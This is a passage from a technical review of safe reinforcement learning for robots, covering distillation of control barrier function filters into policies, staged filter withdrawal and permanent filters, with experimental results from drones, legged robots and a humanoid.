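A filter has an advantage over a human expert here because it can compute an action for any state, including one that no robot has visited. The engineer can find the right action at h = −0.02 by entering that number into the formula.

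In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had already trained a driving model on invented situations, altering recordings of expert driving to create collisions and departures from the road. The expert had not shown the correct action for these cases, so the researchers added losses that penalise colliding or leaving the road. The resulting model drove a real car.

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, query a filter only at states on the boundary of the safe set. The system cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary, so the network's errors elsewhere affect performance but not safety. The filter has to be stricter than an ordinary CBF filter to leave room for the network's errors. If the condition uses a constant α, the system then stays where

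h ≥ −E²/(2φα).

E combines the network's error at the sampled states with the most its output can change between those states and nearby ones. The parameter φ sets how strict the filter is. With φ = 2, α = 1 and E = 0.2, h never falls below −0.01.

In simulation, the networks balanced a pendulum and drove a car around a track using camera images. The lowest values of h were 0.028 and 0.030, so neither system left its original safe set. However, the runs lasted only one second for the pendulum and three for the car, and the filters were probably less strict than the theorem requires. The method also needs a fine grid over the boundary, which is practical for a pendulum with two state variables or a car with three, but less practical for three robots moving in a plane, whose positions and velocities add up to twelve.

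### Distillation for teams of robots

Gadipudi and colleagues sample states at random instead. Their filter for teams of robots takes a lot of computation to keep running because it solves one joint problem with a constraint for every pair of robots, which means 3 constraints for three robots and 190 for twenty. The filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action, while the policy they want to deploy uses only what each robot senses nearby.

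As described earlier, they train the policy on executed actions with implicit Q-learning (IQL). At each update they add a distillation loss over 256 states. About 40% of these are synthetic, with robots placed within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading toward it. Another 30% come from the replay buffer, and the remaining 30% are buffer states with the positions shifted at random. In each state, a hand-written controller proposes moving toward the goal, with a sideways component near obstacles so that robots don't get stuck. The filter corrects this proposal, and the result is the label y. The loss is

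L = average of ‖π − y‖² / u_max²,

where u_max is the largest action a robot can take in each direction. A further penalty applies to any part of the policy's action that violates the constraints. Gadipudi and colleagues call the method off-support safety-filter distillation, since it trains the policy on states outside the support of the data, meaning states that the data do not contain.

No robot executes an action in these states, and none of the training runs had a collision. But when Gadipudi and colleagues periodically tested three-robot policies without the filter, the robots collided in almost every episode early in training. The collision rate fell below 20% after 50,000 to 80,000 training steps and stayed near 5% over the last 100,000 of the 300,000 steps.

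### From training loss to collision probability

Gadipudi and colleagues prove a chain of bounds relating L to the probability of a collision. For example, a robot near a wall might have u_max = 2 m/s, α = 2 per second, a margin of 0.05 m and a loss of 0.0004.

- The loss gives the typical distance between the policy's action and the label, which is 2 × √0.0004 = 0.04 m/s.
- That distance limits the residual ν, the amount by which the policy violates the filter's condition. The label satisfies the condition, so an action 0.04 m/s away from it can violate the condition by at most 0.04 m/s. For a constraint between two robots, the limit is √2 times the distance between their joint action and its label.
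- The residual limits how far the robot can enter the margin. By the result given earlier, there is no collision while the residual stays below α times the margin, which here is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s.
- The typical residual is an average, and individual residuals may exceed 0.1. The probability of a collision at a given step is therefore at most C × 0.04²/0.1², or 16% times the coverage constant C introduced earlier.

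Errors do not compound here as they do in Ross and colleagues' T²ε bound, but the final bound is small only when the loss is very low. With C = 1, a bound of 1% requires a loss of 0.000025.

The policies that Gadipudi and colleagues trained fall far short of this. One group of policies, for five robots that set their own speeds, had a loss of 0.012 and a typical label error of 0.49 m/s. With α = 3 and a margin of 0.075 m for obstacles, the residual has to stay below 0.225 m/s. The bound on the collision probability calculated from the loss is above 1 and therefore useless. The measured residual was much smaller than the label error, about 0.05 m/s, because many departures from the label, such as moving more slowly, bring no robot closer to an obstacle. Using this residual lowers the bound to roughly 4% per step for one obstacle, which is still useless over an episode of up to 1,000 steps.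 These policies actually collided in 0.7% of episodes. At these values the training loss guarantees very little about the policy's safety, although Gadipudi and colleagues write that it certifies it.

The loss is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 policies for speed-controlled robots, the rank correlation between loss and collision rate was 0.86, where 1 would mean that a higher loss always went with more collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues also checked the inequalities in the chain on 75 trained policies and found no violations. Because the inequalities are proven, this check mainly confirms that the code matches the theory.

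The coverage constant C is easier to control in distillation than in ordinary training because the engineer chooses the states. On the training scenes, the measured C was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls but reached 8 for pairs of robots. Nothing guarantees a low C in a new environment, and measuring it there requires running the policy without its filter.

Pairs of robots are harder because the filter's output for one robot depends on what the other is about to do, which the first can't observe. A policy with local sensing therefore can't match the filter's outputs exactly, but it doesn't have to, because the robots can divide the constraint. If the filter lets two robots approach each other at 1.2 m/s, each may contribute 0.6 m/s. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that robots that set their own speeds never collide with each other if each exceeds its share by less than half of α times the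 margin, which is 0.3 m/s with their settings.

For robots that control acceleration, known as double integrators, the bound has an extra term that grows with the length of the time step. In a simulated worst case, with a robot passing an obstacle sideways, the discrete steps used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of a 0.1 m margin. That leaves almost no room for policy errors, so for these robots Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. The ablation, the larger teams and the flights described below all used double integrators.

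### Aliasing and coverage in the ablation

Gadipudi and colleagues trained five versions of the policy with three robots and four obstacles, then ran them without the filter. They also tested the policies, with no further training, on teams of sixteen robots with two obstacles. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with 100 episodes per seed. An episode counts as a collision if any robot hits anything.

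| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

SAC and IQL trained behind the same filter, so neither had data on collisions, but SAC learned from proposed actions and IQL from executed ones. The drop from 98.3% to 8.0% therefore suggests that aliasing caused most of SAC's failures. The coverage gap could explain the remaining 8.0%, as well as the failure of both versions with sixteen robots, where close encounters are far more common than in training. The larger team also differs from the training scenes in other ways, so the gap may not explain all of those collisions.

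Distillation removed the collisions in the training scenes even with SAC, whose critic still learned from aliased data, so a direct label can evidently outweigh a misleading critic. Distillation also helped with sixteen robots, although the distillation states never contained more than three robots. The policy probably learned how to behave close to another robot, and this carried over to the larger group.

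The last row, distillation alone, complicates the case for combining the two kinds of learning. It was as safe as any other version with three robots and the safest with sixteen, and it reached over 92% of goals without learning from rewards. The hand-written controller could already steer robots to their goals, and the network learned to imitate its filtered actions. With sixteen robots, adding reinforcement learning raised the share of goals reached by seven percentage points but also increased collisions. The labels would be much less useful for a task with no adequate hand-written controller, such as climbing stairs.

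The balance between the two losses also matters more than results in the training scenes suggest. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the distillation weight to a fifth of its original value, the three robots reached 97.9% of goals and still never collided, but teams of sixteen collided in 36% of episodes. With double the original weight, teams of sixteen collided in 1.3% of episodes.

The ablation includes no version that uses distillation on buffer states only, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the synthetic states and how much from the labels. IQL is the closest comparison, since it imitates the filter's executed actions in buffer states, and its 8.0% suggests that the synthetic states matter.

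### Comparison with CBF-RL

Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with CBF-RL, which combines the filter with a penalty. The table shows collisions without a filter, then the share of goals reached, with 300 episodes per entry. The robots sensed only their surroundings.

| Robots / obstacles | Control | Distilled policy | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | speed | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99.3% |
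| 3 / 2 | speed | 0% / 100% | 5.7% / 37.7% |
| 3 / 4 | speed | 0% / 95.4% | 4.7% / 0% |
| 1 / 4 | acceleration | 0% / 100% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| 3 / 2 | acceleration | 0% / 100% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| 3 / 4 | acceleration | 0% / 93.4% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

The distilled policies had no collisions in any of the 1,800 episodes. The result for any single row is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

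With three robots and four obstacles, CBF-RL failed to learn the task, and its robots reached at most 13% of goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that CBF-RL's penalty discourages robots from approaching any constraint, and every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. The clearest comparison is therefore the test with three acceleration-controlled robots and two obstacles, where both methods reached nearly all goals and CBF-RL collided in 22.7% of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues also trained CBF-RL with SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO with a single robot. They chose the penalty weight for their version from three values using one seed. The largest value worked best, so a still larger one might have done better.

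Another test of CBF-RL found only a small benefit without the filter. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), which tested policies among 20 obstacles, an ordinarily trained policy collided in 19.4% of runs, and a policy trained with CBF-RL and run without a filter collided in 15.6%. Adding a CBF filter to the ordinary policy reduced its collision rate to 10.8%.

Under the distilled policies, robots with local sensing tended to stop where two obstacles left a narrow gap, so 5% to 7% of them never reached their goals in the scenes with three robots and four obstacles. The hand-written controller is probably one cause, because the filter itself reached only 95% of goals in those scenes. Policies that observed the whole scene went through the gaps and reached about 99% of goals, but collided in 7% to 8% of episodes.

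Network design may matter more than sensing range in the results of Gadipudi and colleagues, although they conclude that local sensing is safer. Their locally sensing policies used an attention network, which takes a separate description of each nearby object and can handle any number of them, while the other policies used a different network. With an unlimited sensing range, the attention network still had no collisions and reached 95.0% of goals.

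### Larger teams and real drones

The attention network also allows a policy trained with three robots to run unchanged on a larger team. In tests with two obstacles and no filter, teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. With random starting points and goals, the collision rate stayed below 1% for teams of up to sixteen and rose to 3.3% at twenty, while over 99% of the robots reached their goals. When the robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, collisions appeared only in teams of more than twelve.

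Distillation saved a lot of computation. Each robot's policy took 0.6 milliseconds per step regardless of team size. The joint filter took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, which is about a third of the 50 milliseconds between control steps. The filter's times exclude the time needed to collect every robot's state.

Gadipudi and colleagues then flew groups of three and five Crazyflie quadrotors at a fixed height without a filter or further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a laptop computed each drone's action ten times a second. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them into each other. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to 27%.

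The flights also allowed more room for error than the simulation. The real obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 0.16 m, but the policy received a radius of 0.30 m to allow for the drone's size and tracking errors. In four flights a drone entered this larger circle, which would have counted as a collision in the simulator. Three other flights used virtual obstacles.

### Distilling a filter into another filter

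Distillation can also produce a new filter that stays on at deployment. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot with only a colour camera and a speed sensor. The teacher, used in simulation, is a CBF filter that is given the exact positions of obstacles and a walking person. The student is a network that takes three recent camera frames, the robot's speed and a proposed action, and outputs a safe action. It can therefore protect policies it had no part in training.

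Because the student is a filter, its training data must cover different proposals as well as states. Yoo and colleagues recorded runs in which the robot executed the policy's actions and runs in which it executed the teacher's, so the data include the near-collisions that filtered runs leave out. They then altered the proposals at random and had the teacher correct each one, which increased the data for each location from 1.5 million to 12 million examples. They also made the teacher ignore anyone who had not appeared in the three frames, since the student can't learn to react to a person it can't see. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots have the same difficulty with their neighbours' intentions.

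The table shows averages over three locations and three navigation policies in simulation.

| Filter | Reached the goal safely | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| Student (camera only) | 74.0% | 86.1% |
| Teacher (exact positions) | 76.8% | 91.5% |

On the real robot, the student reduced collisions from 51 of 90 runs to 19 of 90, but it has no formal guarantee. Yoo and colleagues trained a separate student for each location, using a photorealistic copy of that location, so a robot that moves to a new building would need a new filter.

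## Withdrawing the filter in stages, or simulating what it prevented

Penalties and distillation teach a policy which actions the filter rejects, but not how much harm those actions would do. An engineer can supply that information by letting a few unsafe actions through during training or by simulating their consequences in a model.

### What a real consequence costs

Suppose the filter lets an unsafe proposal through with probability β and replaces it otherwise. Let H be the harm, meaning the return of the replacement minus the return of the unsafe action. If the algorithm stores proposed actions, it learns

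Q(unsafe) = Q(replacement) − βH.

The learned gap is βH instead of H, and n unsafe proposals lead to about βn violations. At the ledge, falling is about 100 points worse than turning, so H is about 100. If β = 0.01, the learned gap is about 1, and the robot falls about 100 times in 10,000 unsafe proposals.

Lowering β makes each proposal less risky, but it also makes the gap harder to detect. Each unsafe proposal costs either nothing or H, so the average over n proposals has a standard error of about H√(β/n). Dividing the gap by this error gives

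βH / (H√(β/n)) = √(βn),

which is the square root of the expected number of violations. The ratio is about 10 after 100 falls, whether β is 0.01 and the robot makes 10,000 unsafe proposals or β is 0.1 and it makes 1,000. A smaller β therefore spreads the accidents over more training without reducing the number needed to learn from them. The total does level off as the policy learns and proposes fewer unsafe actions.

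An off-policy algorithm that stores executed actions learns more from each fall because it records "forward" with the full loss of 100. A single fall can therefore reveal the whole gap. Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, in which interruptions occasionally fail, works this way.

A gap of 1 may also be too small to change what the policy does. If the filter's replacement earns 3 more than the best safe action the policy could propose, the policy does better by proposing the unsafe action and letting the filter replace it. Bypassing the filter removes this incentive only if βH is greater than 3, which here means β above 0.03.

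Staged withdrawal mainly suits simulators, because a real robot may not survive 100 falls. It could also suit hardware if violations are undesirable but not dangerous.

### Choosing a schedule

An engineer can withdraw a filter by raising the bypass probability or by loosening its threshold. The two methods differ in the earlier example of action aliasing, where the safe actions run from −1 to 1 and executing action u gives a reward of 1 − (u − 0.6)².

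| Proposed action | Return, limit at 1 | Return, limit loosened to 1.5 | Return, limit at 1 with 10% bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.19 | −1.08 |

Loosening the limit moves the flat region outward but does not remove it, so proposals of 1.5 and 5 still earn the same return. The looser limit also caps how extreme an executed action can be. A bypass gives every unsafe proposal its own average return, but it occasionally allows an action of 5 to be executed.

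A loosened filter may also intervene too late to help. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) studies this problem in driving, where an expert program takes over from a learner. The expert may have no room to recover if it takes over too late, but taking over too early hides the situations that the learner's mistakes produce. When the expert's plans were simulated from states shortly before a takeover, roughly 30% of them still risked a collision.

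How long the filter stays off at a time affects how much of the coverage gap is closed. If the robot reaches a near-failure state only after three unsafe actions in a row, and each has a 10% chance of passing the filter, it will reach that state in at most 0.1% of attempts. Switching the filter off for 10% of whole runs would produce such states far more often.

The engineer also has to decide when to take each step. A fixed timetable is simple but doesn't depend on whether the policy is ready. The intervention rate is a better guide, because a run with the filter on is identical to a run with it off until the first intervention. If the filter prevents all violations and intervenes in a share r of runs, the policy would violate the constraint in at most a share r of runs without it. Switching the filter off in a share β of runs then causes violations in at most a share βr of all runs. To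 keep violations to at most one run in 1,000, β could be 0.5% when r is 20%, and 10% when r has fallen to 1%.

### Phasing out a shield

Carr and colleagues compared sudden and gradual withdrawal in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used six tasks on grids in which the agent does not know its exact state:

- Obstacle: find the exit of a maze with traps, without knowing the starting position or how far each move goes.
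- Refuel: cross the grid without running out of energy, using noisy readings of position and battery level.
- Avoid: reach a goal while keeping away from patrolling robots.
- Evade: reach an escape door ahead of a faster robot.
- Intercept: catch another robot before it leaves the grid.
- Rocks: collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones.

A program called a state estimator tracks every state the agent could be in, given its past observations and actions. The preemptive shield then masks any action that could lead to a state from which the agent can't be certain of reaching its goal safely. The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

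The shield makes rewards much easier to find. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps. But the shield can also be too restrictive. In very short episodes of Refuel, it sends the agent back to recharge so often that an unshielded agent does better, despite the risk of running out of energy.

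Carr and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. Some agents kept the shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it all at once. For others, the probability of applying the shield fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of violations over the six tasks, apparently out of 5,000 episodes in each column, with at most one violation per episode.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
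|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Even when the shield was switched off suddenly, agents committed half as many violations as agents trained without one. Switching it off gradually nearly eliminated violations, and the agents earned about as much reward as those that kept the shield. The abstract describes the agents as remaining safe without the shield, which is a slight overstatement because there were five violations.

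The agents that lost the shield suddenly had about 70 times as many violations to learn from but still ended up less safe, which the bypass calculation alone would not predict. The earlier masking example suggests that this happens because a policy can still strongly favour an unsafe action when the mask comes off. After a sudden switch-off, such a policy fails in most runs, so REINFORCE has few successes to reinforce. During a gradual switch-off, most runs still succeed, so the occasional failure lowers the unsafe action's score before the shield is gone.

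The averages may hide large differences between tasks. In Evade, for example, the shield often doesn't restrict the agent, so removing it should matter little. The low count during gradual withdrawal also includes episodes in which the shield was still mostly active. The agents in this comparison kept the state estimator, so they still needed a model of the environment after losing the shield.

### Making help less forgiving

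Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, change the filter in stages without deliberately allowing any real harm. A program called the teacher chooses from a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states, and moves the learning agent, or student, to a safe state whenever it enters one of them. Being moved does not reduce the student's reward, but there is a limit on how often it may happen. The algorithm enforces the limit with a penalty whose weight rises while the student exceeds it.

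They prove that a student that meets this limit will also be safe alone if the limit is strict enough. Without the teacher, the student can fail only by passing through states where the teacher used to rescue it or by reaching states where the teacher couldn't help. So the expected number of rescues plus the expected number of failures under the teacher must not exceed the number of failures the engineer will accept. For example, a student that needs a rescue in 10% of runs could fail in 10% of runs without the teacher.

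The teacher moves to the next intervention once the student's average return is above one threshold and its use of interventions is below another. The teacher learns these thresholds, and the order of interventions, by training a series of students and comparing their final performance. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) avoids this preliminary training by using rules of thumb to schedule a safety budget, but its learners continue training after a violation instead of being moved to safety.

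In the first experiment, students crossed a 10-by-10 frozen lake, on which they slipped sideways 20% of the time. When a student came near a hole, a teacher moved it back either one step (a soft reset) or to the start (a hard reset). With only soft resets, students reached the goal in 83% to 85% of runs once the teacher was gone. They had learned to rely on undoing mistakes. With only hard resets, they never reached the goal. The learned teacher began with soft resets and then switched to hard ones, and its students succeeded in 96% of unsupervised runs. Students that trained without a teacher succeeded in 77% and each failed more than 3,000 times in training, while the supervised students never failed in training.

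In the second experiment, students landed a spacecraft on a pad surrounded by rough ground they could not sense. The interventions kept the craft inside a narrow or wide funnel above the pad. The table shows averages over ten students.

| Training | Successful landings, no teacher | Failures, no teacher | Failures in training, per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
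| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,229 |

This directly tests loosening a filter's threshold during training. The narrow funnel helped students learn quickly but kept them out of much of the state space, and they failed most often when the funnel was removed. Widening it partway through training cut their failures to about a third. These students were almost as good as those trained without a teacher, and they crashed far less during training.

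The training counts leave out any accidents during the tests used to compare versions of the teacher. In these tests, Turchetta and colleagues ran the finished students in the original task without supervision. For the frozen lake, they tested 30 students this way before they had their final teacher. Such tests would be risky on hardware. The researchers suggest learning the teacher in simulation and then using it to train physical robots. They found that a teacher optimised for one kind of student also worked for students with noisy sensors or a smaller network.

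### A limit on takeovers

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps the filter on throughout training but requires the learner to use it less and less. The filter is a previously trained driving policy, the expert, which takes over whenever it would be unlikely to choose the learner's proposed action. The algorithm limits takeovers per drive and enforces the limit by adjusting the weight of a takeover penalty. The learner, a version of SAC, also trains on the expert's actions during takeovers.

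This filter prevents accidents and also drives well, so the learner has a strong incentive to trigger it. Without the limit, the learner steered straight for the edge of the road to make the expert take over. When Peng and colleagues tested this policy without the expert, it left the road and never completed a drive. A policy trained with the limit completed 85% of drives on 50 new simulated road layouts, against 86% for the expert. It had 0.56 collisions per drive, compared with 8.68 for ordinary SAC trained with a collision penalty.

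The rule for when the expert intervened made a large difference. Peng and colleagues also tried a rule closer to an ordinary safety filter, in which the expert took over when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The resulting policy completed only 57% of drives. They argue that simple rules can't cover every dangerous situation. An extremely strict expert was no better. It drove all the time, so the learner couldn't reduce takeovers, and the penalty weight grew until training broke down.

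Because the expert still handled dangerous situations, the learner faced few real consequences of its mistakes. The method reduces the learner's dependence on the expert mainly through an adjustable penalty and imitation, so it is a poor test of whether the learner would benefit from experiencing its own mistakes.

### Simulating the rejected action

Simulating the blocked action in a model could reveal the full harm H without a real violation. At the ledge, the robot would turn while a program simulated "forward" and stored a loss of 100.

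*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds this idea to a simplex filter. While the backup controller is in control, the system samples what the learned policy would do and uses the samples to retrain it. The retraining reward penalises actions from which the backup could not recover. A related paper, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), describes two versions of retraining. The first, "shadow mode", simulates the policy's proposed action for one time step to compute its reward. The second trains on the backup controller's action and its real reward. The second is the paper's preferred version because it needs no simulation or model, but it provides no direct evidence about the rejected action.

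Simulating only one step can also miss the harm. In the earlier wall example, the robot is 0.6 metres away and moving at 1 m/s when the policy proposes full throttle. After 0.1 seconds it is still almost half a metre from the wall, so a reward that penalises only collisions gives no penalty. But h has fallen to −0.22, so the robot can no longer stop in time. A reward based on h would penalise this, and would work much like an intervention penalty. A longer simulation would also give the collision speed, which is about 0.5 m/s if the robot brakes fully from then on and 1.5 m/s if it keeps accelerating.

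In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the policy entirely on longer simulated runs. They run the real system behind a simplex filter and use its data to train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. With this model, they simulate the policy without the filter, starting from states in the real runs, and update the policy on the results. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, it ends and earns no further reward.

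This resembles the way SAILR ends a run at an intervention, but without the extra penalty, so a policy that fails loses only its future rewards. That is a clear incentive to stay safe in a balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step. If the reward for each step is negative, however, ending the run early could be an advantage.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the policy without its filter after every update. On the real system, the filtered policy had no violations at the end of training in any of ten tasks. They report that the underlying policy was still unsafe at that point, which they attribute to a trade-off between reward and safety. They present the unfiltered results only as learning curves. In one of the ten tasks, a hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step, so the lack of violations there reflects only the backup controller.

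The model may be part of the problem because it learns mostly from filtered runs and has little data on the actions and states that the filter prevents. Far from its data, this model predicts that the state will not change, so it could predict that an untried burst of throttle would not move the robot. The filter allows for the model's uncertainty when it checks an action, but the policy can still learn from simulated runs in which the harm never appears. Short simulations could also end before a failure occurs. The experiments do not separate these explanations from the weak incentive.

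If the robot already trains in a simulator, the program doesn't need to learn a model. It can copy the simulator's current state, run the rejected action in the copy, and let the original run continue with the filter on. The simulated consequences are exact for the training environment, though not necessarily for the real one. The copies can also supply near-failure states, which a filter can label with safe actions, as in distillation.

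## Keeping the filter at deployment

An engineer who never plans to remove the filter may not need penalties, distillation or staged withdrawal. All three take extra work, and the policies they produce can still fail when the filter is off.

### A theorem for permanent filters

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a policy can train and operate behind the same filter without any loss of long-run performance, provided that the filter blocks only what it must. They begin with a set of failure states that must never occur. The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in that set. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state s of the safe set:

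- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever action a the policy proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

In the wall example, the simplex and plain projection filters are perfect, apart from small errors due to the time step. The CBF filter with α = 1 is not perfect because it halves the throttle two metres from the wall, where full throttle is still safe.

The theorem also assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It has three parts:

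- No run ever leaves the safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges with the filter on, if it still explores enough.
- If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered system, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

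The proof of the last part treats the filter as part of the environment. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a ranges over all possible proposals, φ(s, a) ranges over all the safe actions and no others. The maximum over proposals is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions, which defines the best value without a filter for a policy restricted to safe actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

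On this view, the policy's dependence on the filter is harmless. At the ledge, even a policy that always proposes "forward" is optimal, and more generally it doesn't matter which of several aliased proposals the policy picks. However, the theorem concerns the limit of training, and aliasing can still slow learning.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a wall. They trained SAC policies behind two filters that shared a learned backup policy. One filter used a network to estimate whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely.

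Training with the simulating filter produced no violations in any of the five runs on either task. Training with the other filter produced some, but fewer than ordinary SAC training. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained with ordinary SAC, and the simulating filter also sped up learning on the circle task. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. The backup policy and safety estimate had already trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as long as the comparison period, and probably learned about failures from ones that occurred during that earlier training.

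### When the filter changes or drops out

The third part of the theorem holds only if the policy's proposals go through the filter it trained with. Replacing one perfect filter with another keeps the robot safe but can lower its return. For example, if the policy proposes full throttle 0.6 metres from the wall, the projection filter makes the robot coast, while the simplex filter makes it brake hard. The convergence result requires a fixed learning problem, so it does not apply if the filter changes during training.

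If the filter drops out, the policy's proposed actions reach the environment unfiltered, and the theorem no longer guarantees safety or return. Restoring the filter may not help, because the robot may have left the safe set in the meantime, and the theorem assumes that runs start inside it. Near the wall, a tenth of a second of full throttle was enough to leave the set.

### Competing behind a filter

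If a robot has an opponent, the opponent can look for weaknesses in the robot's policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), by Wu, Yang and colleagues, extends the theorem to two-player games in which a player who violates a safety rule loses at once. The paper measures a policy's exploitability, which is how far its result against the most damaging opponent falls below the result when both sides play ideally. Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

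Wu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. A perfect filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so a player who could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game could make the same gain in the filtered game. At an equilibrium of the filtered game, no player can gain by switching. The result doesn't cover opponents who are willing to break the safety rules.

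S2C first trains a safety filter against a simulated adversary, then trains the task policy with the filter on, without penalizing the policy when the filter intervenes. The S2C paper describes keeping the same filter on at deployment as critical. The method is tested in a game where two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to reach the other's line first. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

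They compared S2C with four methods that train without a filter, and then added S2C's filter to the policies those methods produced. In the asymmetric version of the game, one robot attacks and the other defends. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without the filter and the second is with it.

| Training | Wins, symmetric | Games without a violation, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Games without a violation, asymmetric |
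|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C (filter always on) | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Run ends at a violation | 56.0% / 51.3% | 84.2% / 87.6% | 68.1% / 46.0% | 69.7% / 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% / 53.5% | 75.9% / 89.2% | 51.4% / 41.6% | 68.9% / 76.6% |
| Limit on violations | 37.6% / 40.5% | 65.3% / 84.3% | 22.3% / 30.6% | 46.9% / 71.4% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37.2% / 44.6% | 69.1% / 91.5% | 63.0% / 49.5% | 67.6% / 75.7% |

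In the symmetric game, adding the filter late made every policy safer and changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 points, although some of these results varied widely between seeds. The strongest opponent in the symmetric tournament beat S2C by a net 11% of games and the other methods by a net 54% to 75%.

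S2C still committed violations in about a tenth of its games, so its learned filter is far from perfect and the theorem applies only loosely. The study doesn't include S2C policies with the filter off, so we don't know how much they depend on it.

Wu and colleagues also tested real robots against a human. The S2C robot scored in seven of ten attacks and defended successfully in seven of ten defences. The best unfiltered method scored in five attacks and defended successfully in six, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter ran on the robot's own small computer 50 times a second, but an external tracking system supplied the positions of both players.

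### A filter for a humanoid

*FAITH* (October 2026) applies the same principle to a humanoid with 29 joints that has to keep its whole body away from a person. Its filter is a network that outputs the corrected action directly. The network is trained to choose the action expected to do the least harm when no safe action exists. For example, when a hard push made a fall unavoidable, the robot fell away from the person.

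In *FAITH*'s simulated walking task, a robot trained and run with a safety filter stayed out of the protected area in 99.95% of 4,096 runs and earned 97% of the return of a policy trained and run without one. The unfiltered policy entered the area in about a fifth of its runs. Adding a CBF filter to that policy after training kept 99.71% of runs safe and gave almost the same return as *FAITH*, so training with the filter brought little extra reward on this task.

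Training through the filter mattered more for a simulated car driving around a circle. The policy trained through the filter had a return of 19.2 and no violations. Without that training, the return was 9.0 and 1.6% of runs had a violation. A new policy trained from scratch behind the finished filter reached 18.5 with no violations, so one filter can work with more than one policy.

*FAITH* builds on the theorem of Oh and colleagues, but its filter is learned and approximate, so the deployed robot has no formal guarantee. Its tests on a physical humanoid were demonstrations, and it reports no failure statistics for them.

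### Filters for large pretrained policies

Some policies are too large or too costly for their users to retrain behind a filter. One example is a vision-language-action policy, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, added filters to three such policies in simulated household and tabletop tasks. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, pressed too hard or tilted what it was carrying.

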